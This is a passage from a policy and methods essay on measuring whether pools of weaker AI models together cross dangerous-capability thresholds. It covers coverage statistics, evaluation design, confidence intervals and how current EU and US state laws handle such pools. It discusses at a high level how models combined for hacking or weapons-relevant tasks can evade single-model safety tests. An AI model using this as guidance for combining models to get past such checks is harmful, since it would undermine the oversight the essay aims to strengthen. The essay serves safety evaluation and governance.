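| With Minimax M2.7 | 45.3% |
| With Minimax M2.7 and GPT-5.5 | 50.7% |
| All nine | 57.9% |
| The eight others without Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% |

The last figure follows from the 40 questions that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly. Together, the other eight models therefore answered far more questions correctly than the best model did alone, though this assumes eight answers per question and a perfect way of choosing among them. Minimax M2.7, a cheap open-weight model that ranked fifth on the guideline questions, correctly answered 57 questions that no other model did, the most of any model.

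No model answered the remaining 845 questions (42.1%) correctly. Most of these failures don't seem to come from wrong reference answers, unlike the joint failures that Josef Chen's audit traced to faulty evaluation. Two oncologists reviewed the reference answers to 80 of the 845 questions and agreed that only two were wrong.

That check is weak evidence about the colorectal cases, which supplied only three of the 80 questions but 278 of the 845 failures. For those questions, the right answer was the treatment the patient's doctors chose, and unusual treatments are more likely to be published. The guideline questions are a better measure, and every model failed 567 of them (35.7%).

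Strict scoring may still account for part of the gap. On 481 of the 845 questions, all nine models received partial credit. Two other oncologists checked a sample of the scores and agreed with 97.3% and 91.0% of the "partial" verdicts they saw. If the answers with disputed verdicts deserved full credit and such errors were independent, at least one of the nine models would have answered correctly on between about 105 and 275 of the 481 questions. The true number is probably lower, because most of the partly credited answers contained very little of the expected content. But even when most individual scores are right, scoring errors can noticeably exaggerate how often every model in a large pool fails.

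The failures were concentrated in questions about which guideline, or which part of one, applied to a patient. For 72% of those questions, no model gave the right answer, compared with 22% of the questions about choosing among options at one point in a guideline. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that adding more models of this generation won't close the gap. Their data support this for models that answer once, without tools to look up the guidelines. The study doesn't show how much repeated attempts or a search tool would help.

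The result is only indirect evidence about weapons risk. About 84% of the guideline questions called for more information before treatment, and a model that recommended treatment without it was wrong even if it knew a lot about the disease. Missing an oncology question also doesn't imply a gap in weapons-relevant knowledge. The overall share of failures matters less in laboratory work, where one missing step can stop a project and gaps elsewhere may make no difference. The study supports the narrower claim that models from different developers can fail on many of the same difficult questions in a specialized field.

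### Checking one model against another

Coverage arguably doesn't measure the main benefit of a second model, which is that a novice who can't judge an answer can still ask two models and trust them when they agree.

Checking one model's answers against another's helps a novice less when the models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of four, the models agree on 40% of questions and are right on 90% of those. If instead they are both right on 50% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 25%, each model is still right 60% of the time. They then agree on 75% of questions but are right on only two-thirds of those, which is little better than one model alone. When the models disagree, the novice learns that at least one is wrong, but not which.

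The finance questions in *FinExam-10K* suggest that models share mistakes often enough to matter. In the oncology study, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.6-Plus, which come from different developers, received the same verdict on 80% of questions. Models with their scores would receive the same verdict on at most about 57% by chance.

In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 83.1% of novices with access to models tried to verify what the models told them, but 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. When novices with models were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the internet-only group.

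Assisted novices mostly scored lower than the best model alone, which suggests that comparing models did not work well. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the set had only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them posted online, so this result is weak evidence that comparing models helps.

Experiments with a single model also suggest that lay people add little judgment of their own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), when people rejected an older model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that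 most people get wrong, so that pattern may not hold for easier ones.

Cross-checking models' answers probably helps novices somewhat, especially with mistakes that another model doesn't repeat. It is a poor substitute for a test suite, because models can share an error, and their agreement can't show whether the novice followed the advice correctly.

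## How to measure whether a group of models crosses a threshold

An aggregate threshold is a capability threshold for what a pool of models, rather than a single model, can do within a stated budget. It can be tested only if it specifies the pool's members, the user's skills, the budget, the scaffold, the checker and the number of false answers the user can tolerate. These details matter because, in the studies so far, how strong weaker models appeared depended heavily on the rules of the test, including how answers were checked.

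### What the threshold has to fix

The choice of which models to include in the group affects the result most directly. The group should exclude models above the single-model threshold, since any one of them would put the group over the aggregate threshold by itself. It also needs a cutoff date, because every release enlarges the pool of models, and a rule on whether to include commercial models or only open-weight ones.

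One model can determine whether a group crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted how many of 290 hard mathematics problems models had solved at least once in 127 stored runs. The best single run solved 29%, while all the runs together solved 165 problems, or 57%. Without ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, the total would have been 151, or 52%. Without the 32 runs of GPT-5, it would have been 164. If the threshold had been 55%, the group would have crossed it only because of ChatGPT Agent.

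The scaffold probably explains much of that difference. Epoch AI points out that ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the pool that could search the web. If evaluators gave every model a search tool when testing against a threshold, the pool might solve more problems and ChatGPT Agent might add fewer to the total.

The user is harder to specify. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that an evaluation name the actor, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the model removes. Company thresholds often omit these details. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), they can leave unclear whether the user is a novice or an expert, so tests may underestimate what an expert could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also finds that current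 evaluations lack systematic descriptions of likely attackers.

When evaluators test a pool of models, their own skill can easily affect the result. If AI researchers decide which model gets which part of a task, they have tested what an expert can do with the pool, even if the threshold concerns novices. To test novices, they would have to recruit some, or give the pool a finished tool that a novice could download and run.

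The budget and the checker have to be set together, because checking answers can cost more than producing them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a task at each attempt, an attempt costs $1, and the user has $500 for everything:

| Cost of checking one answer | Attempts the user can afford | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | nearly 100% |
| $9 | 50 | 64% |
| $99 | 5 | 10% |

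If the threshold counted only the cost of running the model, all three users would appear almost certain to succeed. A time limit also limits the chance of success. If each check takes a day and the user can run only one at a time, a month allows 30 attempts and a 45% chance of success. Testing with too small a budget would underestimate the chance of success, since AISI found that strong models keep improving with larger budgets.

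Automatic checks can pass work that experts would reject, but expert review takes time. The US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later tested two AI repair tools on the 63 flaws from the competition's final. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 38% from one tool and 46% from the other. The model calls cost about $120 for one tool and $222 for the other, while reviewing the patches took a person-week per tool. These tools would look much better under a threshold that accepts whatever passes the automatic checks than under one that requires expert approval.

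The competition also penalized false answers. A team lost about 6% of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions for that challenge were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong. The security company Theori had more points than its competitor Trail of Bits before these deductions but finished 8.7 points behind. How heavy the penalty should be depends on how serious a wrong answer is in the field concerned.

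A complete specification might define the pool as all open-weight models released before a given date that are each below the single-model threshold. The user can program but has no security training. They have the best public scaffold, $1,000 and one week, and the money and time must also cover checking answers. The pool crosses the threshold if this user solves half of a fixed set of tasks and submits at most one wrong answer per task.

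### What a new model adds

A developer about to release a model needs to know how it would change what the pool can do. Let C(P) be the coverage of the existing pool P. The new model's contribution is

C(P with the new model) − C(P),

which is the share of tasks that the new model solves and the pool does not.

Suppose that the threshold is 50% and that the existing pool solves 46 of 100 tasks. Two new models are ready for release:

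| New model | Tasks it solves alone | Of these, already solved by the pool | New tasks | Pool's coverage with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 6 | 52% |
| B | 45 | 44 | 1 | 47% |

Model A takes the pool over the threshold and model B doesn't, yet single-model tests would rank B as more dangerous. A single-model threshold of 40% would stop B and clear A. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing a new model with earlier ones. If B were an earlier model that its developer had already judged safe, that comparison would also clear A, because A scores well below B.

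We can't see the difference from the overall scores. With a score of 30%, A could add anywhere from 0 to 30 points to the pool's score, and B could add anywhere from 0 to 45. A model is certain to add something only if it scores higher alone than the whole pool does. B still needs its own test, because a user can solve 45 tasks with it without the trouble of running a pool.

Reversals like this have happened in competitions between problem-solving programs. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (Dang, 2022) examines the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for programs that solve constraint problems such as scheduling. In one track of the 2021 contest, the winner alone reached 49.8% of the score that all the entrants could reach together. Adding Yuck, which had finished second to last, raised this to 62.0%, and no other pair did better. In *A case study of algorithm selection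 for the traveling thief problem* (2016), the algorithm with the lowest individual score contributed the most to the full set.

Dang also discusses a weakness of this measure. Suppose a third model solves exactly the same tasks as A. Whichever of the two is added first contributes six points, and the other contributes nothing. If both are in the pool and an evaluator removes only one, that model seems to contribute nothing, although removing both would lower coverage by six points. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging a model's contribution over every order in which the models could have been added. It would give each of the two models three points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a version that accounts for when each program appeared. For a decision about one release, the simple contribution is more useful because the developer wants to know what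 this model would add to those already available.

A new model can also seem to improve a group's score when the gain comes from extra attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs with different scaffolds, and eight across both runs. If a new model had produced the second run, it would have appeared to contribute two problems, or four percentage points. An evaluator should therefore compare a new model's contribution with the gain from giving the same number of extra attempts to models already in the pool.

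### How certain the result is

Suppose a pool solves 12 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 20%. The 100 tasks are a sample of everything the threshold is meant to cover, and another sample might have given 9 or 16. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the true success rate p at which

P(12 or fewer successes in 100 tasks) = 2.5%.

At p = 20%, this probability is 2.53%. That is slightly too high, so the upper end lies just above 20%, at 20.02%. The lower end, calculated in the same way from the chance of 12 or more successes, is 6.4%. The exact interval therefore just fails to exclude 20%, but other common methods do exclude it:

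| Method | 95% interval for 12 of 100 | Excludes 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.4% to 20.02% | No |
| Wilson | 7.0% to 19.8% | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 5.6% to 18.4% | Yes |
| Exact, upper limit only | up to 18.7% | Yes |

The evaluator has to choose the method for computing the confidence interval before seeing the result, because the choice could decide whether the pool passes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They advise against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation does worst when a pool solves no tasks, which is common in tests of dangerous abilities. Its interval then shrinks to zero, whereas the exact interval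 for 100 tasks still allows a true rate of up to 3.6%.

The uncertainty is larger near 50%. The pool with model A solved 52 of 100 tasks, for an exact interval of about 42% to 62%. The original pool solved 46, for an interval of about 36% to 56%. Either pool's true rate could therefore be above or below the threshold, and distinguishing a true rate of 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 tasks. A also may not contribute more than B. If both contributed equally and solved seven new tasks between them, with none in common, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight.

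These calculations assume that the tasks are unrelated. If the 100 tasks are 20 scenarios with five questions each, the true uncertainty is probably greater than calculated. If the threshold applies only to these 100 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs.

An aggregate threshold needs a rule for results close to it. A cautious rule would treat a pool of models as over the threshold unless the whole uncertainty interval for its score lies below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. Both approaches would flag some harmless pools, but larger tests would reduce their number.

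### Picking the best of many combinations

The intervals above apply to a pool that the evaluator chose in advance. If evaluators test many pools and report the best one, luck inflates its score. Suppose that 50 pools each have a true success rate of 12%. One of them has about a 1.5% chance of solving 20 or more of the 100 tasks. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so would be

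1 − (1 − 0.0147)^50 ≈ 52%.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a formula for the average inflation when somebody reports the best of K noisy results:

inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ.

Each Z is drawn from the standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one result. For a true rate of 12% on 100 tasks, σ is about 3.2 percentage points. The best of 50 draws is on average 2.25σ above the mean, so the best pool would appear to solve about 19% of the tasks. Real pools would show less inflation because they share members, so one lucky success raises several pools' scores at once.

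Public rankings of single models show the effect at a smaller scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two systems tied for the lead at 79.2%, and estimates that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The method repeatedly draws a smaller sample from the stored tasks, picks the winner on that sample, and compares the winner's score there with its score on all the tasks. It accounts for entries that tend to succeed on the same tasks, as overlapping pools would.

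A simpler remedy is to choose the best combination on some of the tasks and measure it on the others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its procedure. It leaves fewer tasks for the final measurement, so the interval is wider. Selection can also make a group look less capable than it is. A developer who wants to show that weaker models pose no threat could report a few combinations that happened to do badly, which is a reason to fix the list of pools before the test.

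### Storing results instead of running every combination

Twenty models can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million pools in total. Suppose one attempt at a task costs $1 and the test has 100 tasks. Running every group of three separately would cost $342,000. Running each model once on every task would cost $2,000, and a computer could then instantly calculate the coverage of any pool from the stored results.

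Measuring whether a group crosses a threshold requires a record of which tasks each model solved. Overall scores aren't enough, since two models that score 30% and 45% could together solve anything from 45% to 75% of the tasks. Keeping the models' answers also helps. When Josef Chen discovered that a faulty grader had made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points, he could grade the stored answers again without paying for new ones. The experiments in his study cost about $270 in total.

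Evaluators rarely need to look at every pool. If each model keeps its own attempts and checking is free, adding a model never lowers coverage, so the evaluator can start with the pool of all 20 models. If it falls below the threshold, every smaller pool does too. If it crosses, the evaluator can look for the smallest or cheapest pool that also crosses. Using standard software, Dang took seconds to find the smallest sets of programs that matched all the entrants together. For larger problems, an evaluator can add whichever model contributes most at each step, which always achieves at least 63% of the coverage of the best pool of the same size. Evaluators can also sample pools at random. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) used a random selection of combinations to estimate each program's contribution to a set of 22.

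With several stored attempts per model, the evaluator can also estimate the effect of different budgets. If model m solves a task with probability p_m at each attempt and makes n_m independent attempts, the pool's chance of solving the task is

1 − ∏ (1 − p_m)^(n_m),

where the product runs over all the models in the pool. Averaging this over the tasks gives the expected coverage for any division of the budget.

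When an evaluator extrapolates from a few stored attempts to many, the estimate is too low on average, because a few attempts often miss rare successes. A safety test can therefore understate the danger. One way to check is to run more attempts on a random selection of unsolved tasks. Epoch AI did this with ten problems that no model had solved, giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and GPT-5 solved none. More attempts also make it easier to tell whether two models differ. In simulations by Cakiroglu and colleagues, the chance of detecting a real gap of about five points rose from 50% to 90% when the number of stored answers per problem increased from 16 to 64.

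### What stored results miss

A table of separate results can't show what happens when models work on each other's output. Suppose a task has three steps, and two models have these chances of completing each one:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| One separate attempt by each | – | – | – | 26% |
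| A does steps 1 and 3, B does step 2 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

An evaluator who combined the stored results would estimate the pair's success rate at 26%, far below a threshold of 50%, but a user who handed the work from one model to the other would succeed 65% of the time.

Failed attempts can also be useful. In five of the seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists, language models wrote inputs meant to trigger a flaw and passed them to fuzzing tools. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, the systems also passed on failed and unfinished inputs, in the hope that fuzzing would turn a nearly working input into a working one. A table of successes would record such an attempt as a zero. Stored results also would not have shown XBOW's gain from having two models take turns.

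Evaluators could estimate how well a group of models would perform by testing each model on each step separately. For each step, they would start every model from the same correct intermediate state and record how often it completes the step. With 20 models and three steps, this takes 60 sets of measurements, whereas testing every way to assign the steps would take 8,000. The estimate assumes that a model works as well from another model's output as from the prepared state, which may be wrong if that output is untidy or contains a hidden mistake. Evaluators would therefore still have to run the combinations with the highest estimates in full.

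### Proposals and trials so far

There are few proposals for testing pools of models against a danger threshold, and no developer or government institute appears to have published a trial of such a test. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, come close to proposing one. They recommend that evaluators use benchmarks and red-team exercises, in which experts play the attacker, to consider interactions between models. But they concentrate on developers of single large models and don't specify a pool, a budget or a rule for combining results.

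The AI Cyber Challenge comes closest to a full trial, although DARPA wanted to improve defenses and set no danger threshold. In the final, in August 2025, each team's system had $85,000 for cloud computing, $50,000 for language models and about 143 hours to work without human help. The organizers also fixed the checker and the penalty for wrong answers in advance. The competition shows that whole systems can be tested with nearly all of these choices settled. However, it did not restrict teams to weaker models, and about 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Trail of Bits, which finished second, avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-level ones would be enough if problems were divided well.

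That result is weaker evidence about mid-level models than it seems. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. Two teams, including Trail of Bits, stopped making progress partway through, probably after one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. A group of models in a complicated scaffold can fail for many reasons unrelated to ability. Crossing a threshold therefore shows that a pool can do so, while a failure to cross it may be due only to bad software.

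Calculating combined coverage from stored results is much easier, and Epoch AI has already done it for mathematics. AISI has run open-weight and closed models on the same 70 short hacking tasks. If it kept the results for each task, it could calculate the open-weight models' combined coverage without running any new tests.

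## Who would be bound by a threshold on combined capability

When a single model crosses a threshold, its developer has to act. A pool of models has no single developer, because the models come from different companies, often in different countries, and a user can combine them without anyone's permission.

Suppose the threshold is 50 of 100 tasks, the available models solve 49 between them, and a small company is about to release a model that would add two. A rule that binds whoever takes the total over the limit would put the whole burden on a company responsible for two of the 51 tasks. If the models had been released in another order, the burden would have fallen on a different company. Regulators could divide the burden among all the contributors, but most of the contributions can't be undone. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep and copy it, so blocking the new model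 would still leave 49 tasks within reach.

### What current laws regulate

Lawmakers have so far attached duties to single models, mostly according to how much computation went into training them. Compute is useful to lawmakers because it is easy to measure. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that a high compute limit also has the advantage of automatically exempting small developers.

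The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, this class covers models that have high-impact capabilities or that the European Commission designates. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's own capabilities pose no systemic risk. The provider of a weaker model could therefore avoid the duties on the grounds that the model is weak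 by itself, however much it adds to the combined capability of a group.

Providers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models in the systemic-risk class "and not AI systems". Its principle of contextual assessment asks signatories to consider the systems a model may become part of, so a signatory could reasonably test its model alongside others. But this duty applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class, so it doesn't cover a pool made up entirely of weaker ones.

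California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the same model, but the law does not combine the operations used to train separate models. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must publish a safety framework and explain how it assesses "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

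New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now has nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, so several companies could together count as one developer, but only if they trained a frontier model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires yearly outside audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in all three state laws as nearly identical.

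None of these definitions counts several models together. Twenty models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each would together have used 18 times California's limit, yet none would be a frontier model under its definition. The EU would presume that each had high-impact capabilities, but only because its limit is ten times lower. Adding up the compute wouldn't be a good rule either, since twenty near-copies of one model can do little more than one of them.

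The California and New York laws cover some combinations of models. When a frontier model causes harm together with other software, the laws exclude that harm only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. If a frontier model does the hard part of a task and weaker models do the rest, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the harm can count. The same harm doesn't count if weaker models cause it alone, even if one large company made them all.

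California's legislature recognized part of this gap, finding that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. In doing so, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. An aggregate threshold would make it hard for developers to tell in advance, because whether a model takes a pool over the limit depends on what other companies release in the meantime.

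The EU can change its limit more easily. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, notes that the Commission may amend the Act's thresholds itself. The think tank wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would be easier to extend to pools of models than one based on compute, because compute doesn't indicate whether two models solve different tasks.

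### Pool tests by each developer

The smallest change would be for each developer to measure, before release, what its model adds to the models people can already use. The developer has the unreleased model and can still withhold it. California and New York require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that promised this test in its framework would be legally required to run it. In New York, breaking that promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

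Those penalties also give companies a reason not to promise anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a dangerous property triggers legal duties, developers have an incentive not to look for it. They would have the same incentive not to look for dangerous combinations. Outside auditors in Illinois check whether a developer has complied, so they would help only if the framework already included tests for such combinations.

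Testing new models separately can also fail to show that the pool has crossed the threshold. Suppose the pool solves 46 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and two companies release models in the same week. Each model adds three tasks, so each company correctly reports a total of 49. If the six tasks are all different, the pool now solves 52, but neither company has reported it. To prevent this, somebody would need access to both models before release.

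An industry body with legal powers could set one pool, one budget and one list of tasks for all its members. Lawfare describes a proposal for a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer, subject to oversight by an agency and the courts. It reports that the US executive branch is considering the idea. The usual criticisms are that companies would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle the industry. For weaker models, a bigger problem is that many of their makers are not frontier developers and wouldn't be members.

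### Regulating developers by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the individual model. Their example is a law that covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI models. A covered company might have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of the models or systems it trains, stores or deploys. This duty would not depend on where one model ends and the next begins.

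Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that limits on training compute were already failing when they wrote. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly fell below that limit, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They ask whether dozens or hundreds of such models working in parallel are really less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

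They also describe two models that could each pass single-model tests. One is a capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public data about making biological threats. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Using the two together could create serious risks that neither poses alone. If one company owns both, regulation by company makes that company responsible for the combination.

A company might try to avoid being bound by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with methods they already use, such as the tests of common control in banking law. They expect evasion to be obvious because only five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier models.

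Under the California and New York laws, one large model triggers the duties, but some of those duties concern the whole company, including its internal governance and cybersecurity. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. However, the frameworks required by these laws only have to cover a company's frontier models, so its smaller ones can still go unassessed.

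Regulation by size does little about a pool assembled from several companies' models. Many of the open-weight models in the studies of code scanning and network attacks came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which a spending rule in US law might not reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach could leave out too much if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier. A second set of rules might work if only a few firms had those abilities. Restrictions on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such restrictions would work without close international coordination. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

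### A public body that tests the pool

A government institute could test the pool without deciding who is responsible for it. AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models, which they can download without the developer's cooperation. Either could rerun a pool test after each important release and warn those who would have to respond, such as software maintainers or companies that sell synthetic DNA. The institute would choose the pool and the tasks, so developers could not pick comparisons that suited them. If companies also gave it early access to their models, it could detect when two upcoming releases would together cross the threshold.

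New York is creating an office that could do a little of this. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the office had opened registration for large frontier developers by November 2026. From January 2028 it must publish a yearly report covering anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. The report could include pool results. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

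But those reports come from frontier developers, so they would contain little about weaker models. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. An ability could therefore appear in a closed model and then in a freely downloadable one between two yearly reports. Public testing would have to be timed to model releases rather than done once a year.

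The more basic weakness is that a warning restricts nobody. It helps only if defenders have the time and money to act on it. A detailed warning would also show attackers which models to combine. The institute could publish the result and give the details only to those who need them, but some details would probably leak if thousands of software maintainers had to know.

### Systems made of many agents

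*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The agents might form a group with a common purpose, as people do in a company. They might also just trade with each other, with prices coordinating their work as in a financial market, and together achieve what none could alone. This would be the division of labor between models on a much larger scale, possibly without anyone having planned it.

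Regulators could require the operators of platforms where AI agents interact to register each agent under the name of a responsible person, record what the agents exchange, and be able to halt them. Operators can monitor the combinations that actually form, which matters because evaluators can't test every combination of thousands of agents in advance.

The arrangement suits companies whose agents combine in unintended ways. It is much less useful against someone who deliberately combines downloaded models on a private computer, because no platform operator is there to keep records or step in. Most of the evidence on weaker models concerns the second case, including AISI's simulated attacks, whose agents would not have needed a marketplace.

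### Strengthening defenses

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want to reduce risk in ways beyond aligning models and preventing their spread. They favor a broad range of protections and consider society's resilience the most neglected of them.

Their argument applies well to pools, though it isn't specifically about them. A hospital that repairs its software is better protected whichever models an attacker combines, including models that no evaluator has tested. Defenses may also work particularly well against weaker models, because frequent failures give defenders more chances to notice an attack, as in the earlier ten-step example.

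Better defenses take time, however, and organizations with little money or staff will get them last. Some harms are also much harder to defend against than others. A maintainer can distribute a software fix within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who otherwise focus on developers, think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous abilities spread. They add that defenders would probably need frontier models themselves, so rules that keep those models from everyone could weaken the defense.

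People who rely on defenses still need measurement, because they have to decide which systems to protect first and how quickly, and that depends on what attackers can do with the models they have.

### Does a crossed threshold guide any decision?

One objection to an aggregate threshold is that it can be useful only once. Adding a model never reduces the number of tasks a pool can solve if checking answers takes no effort. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight models already in the pool. Once the pool reaches 50%, every later test will give the same result whether the new model adds no tasks or twenty, so the test can't help a regulator decide about the next release.

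This is a good argument against using the threshold to approve or block individual models. For that, the regulator would need to know what the new model adds, which can still be measured after the threshold is crossed. But some decisions have to be made only once. A government might start requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders, or stop assuming that restrictions on one strong model keep an ability out of reach. For these decisions, it needs to know when the threshold is crossed. It should know early enough to act, so the test also needs a warning level, perhaps at 40%.

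The threshold can also have several cost levels. Suppose the cheapest way for a pool to solve half the tasks costs $20,000 in January, $4,000 in July and $600 the following January. Pools would then have crossed the $10,000 level by July and the $1,000 level by the following January, but not the $100 level. Each crossing means more people can afford the ability, so each could justify a different response.

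A pool of models can also fall back below some aggregate thresholds after crossing them. If the tasks are attacks on named programs, evaluators can repeat the test on the current versions. Suppose a pool solves 52 of 100 such tasks, and maintainers then repair the flaws behind 12 of those 52. Unless the pool finds new ways in, it now solves 40 and no longer crosses the threshold. Repeating the test would show whether defenders were keeping up. This would work less well in biology, because the dangerous properties of a known virus can't be patched.

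The objection therefore defeats using an aggregate threshold to decide whether a single model can be released, but it is much weaker against using the threshold to decide when governments and defenders should act.

### Does counting other models excuse each developer?

The second objection is that a developer allowed to count other companies' models will use them as an excuse to release its own. Koessler and colleagues warned of this, and the companies' marginal risk clauses already allow a version of it. Suppose three companies have models that can each help with the same dangerous task. Each can truthfully argue that withholding its model would change nothing, because the other two are available. All three models stay on the market, although the companies could have prevented the harm by withholding them together.

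Whether the excuse works depends on how the models combine and on the baseline. Here is what one of three models adds to a person's ability to do the task:

| What the task requires | Added to a baseline from before all three models | Added when the other two are already available |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the models | Everything | Nothing |
| Any two of them | Nothing | Nothing |
| All three | Nothing | Everything |

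In the first row, every company is exempt if its model is compared with today's models, but none is exempt if the comparison is with an old baseline. The last row shows the reverse, because each model looks harmless by itself and only a test that includes the other two shows that withholding any one of them would prevent the harm. Counting other companies' models can therefore expose a danger as well as hide one. A regulator could require both comparisons and act on whichever gives the higher figure.

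The middle row is harder because neither comparison reveals anything once all three models are out. The danger can be caught only just before the second model is released, by testing it together with the first. This is a reason to run pool tests at every release, since a yearly test could come too late.

California and New York law already prevents a developer from dismissing a risk by showing that a competitor's model gives the same instructions. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model". New York's law does let a large developer argue, after harm has occurred, that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. That rule concerns blame for a particular incident, so it doesn't remove the duty to assess the risk beforehand.

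A stricter remedy would let pool results add to a developer's duties but never reduce them. However, it could hold back a model that adds no danger and would help defenders. An exception might be reasonable if an independent institute had measured the pool, because the developer could not then choose the comparison.

With such rules, the second objection is a reason to control how companies use pool results, not to avoid measuring pools. The rules would not solve the problem that, when a task needs all three models, the duty falls on whichever company releases the third. Under the California and New York laws, even that company would have no duty if its model took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.
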